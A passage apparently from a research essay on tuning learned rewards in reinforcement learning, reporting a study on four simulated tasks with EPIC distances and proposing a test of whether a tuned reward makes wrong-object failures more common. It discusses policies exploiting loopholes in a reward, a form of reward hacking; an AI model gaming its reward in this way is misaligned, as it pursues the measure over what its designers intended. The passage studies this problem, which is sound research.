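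On four simulated tasks, policies learned faster with the tuned reward, which also moved closer to the true reward. Its EPIC distance from the true reward fell from 0.43 to 0.28 on the pole task and from 0.34 to 0.31 on a reaching task. So a reward can be tuned while a policy optimises it without opening new loopholes that outweigh the benefit. But Koussios and colleagues had first fitted the encoder to the true reward until it partly worked, and they tuned the reward with known symmetries instead of a few labelled examples. Learning curves and EPIC distances also don't distinguish failures caused by exploiting the reward from ordinary ones.

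A first version of the missing test would not require training any policies. Researchers could collect a few hundred attempts by a starting policy, label the wrong-object failures, and score every attempt with both the frozen and the tuned reward. The rule from *CriticHack* would then predict which reward makes those failures more common.
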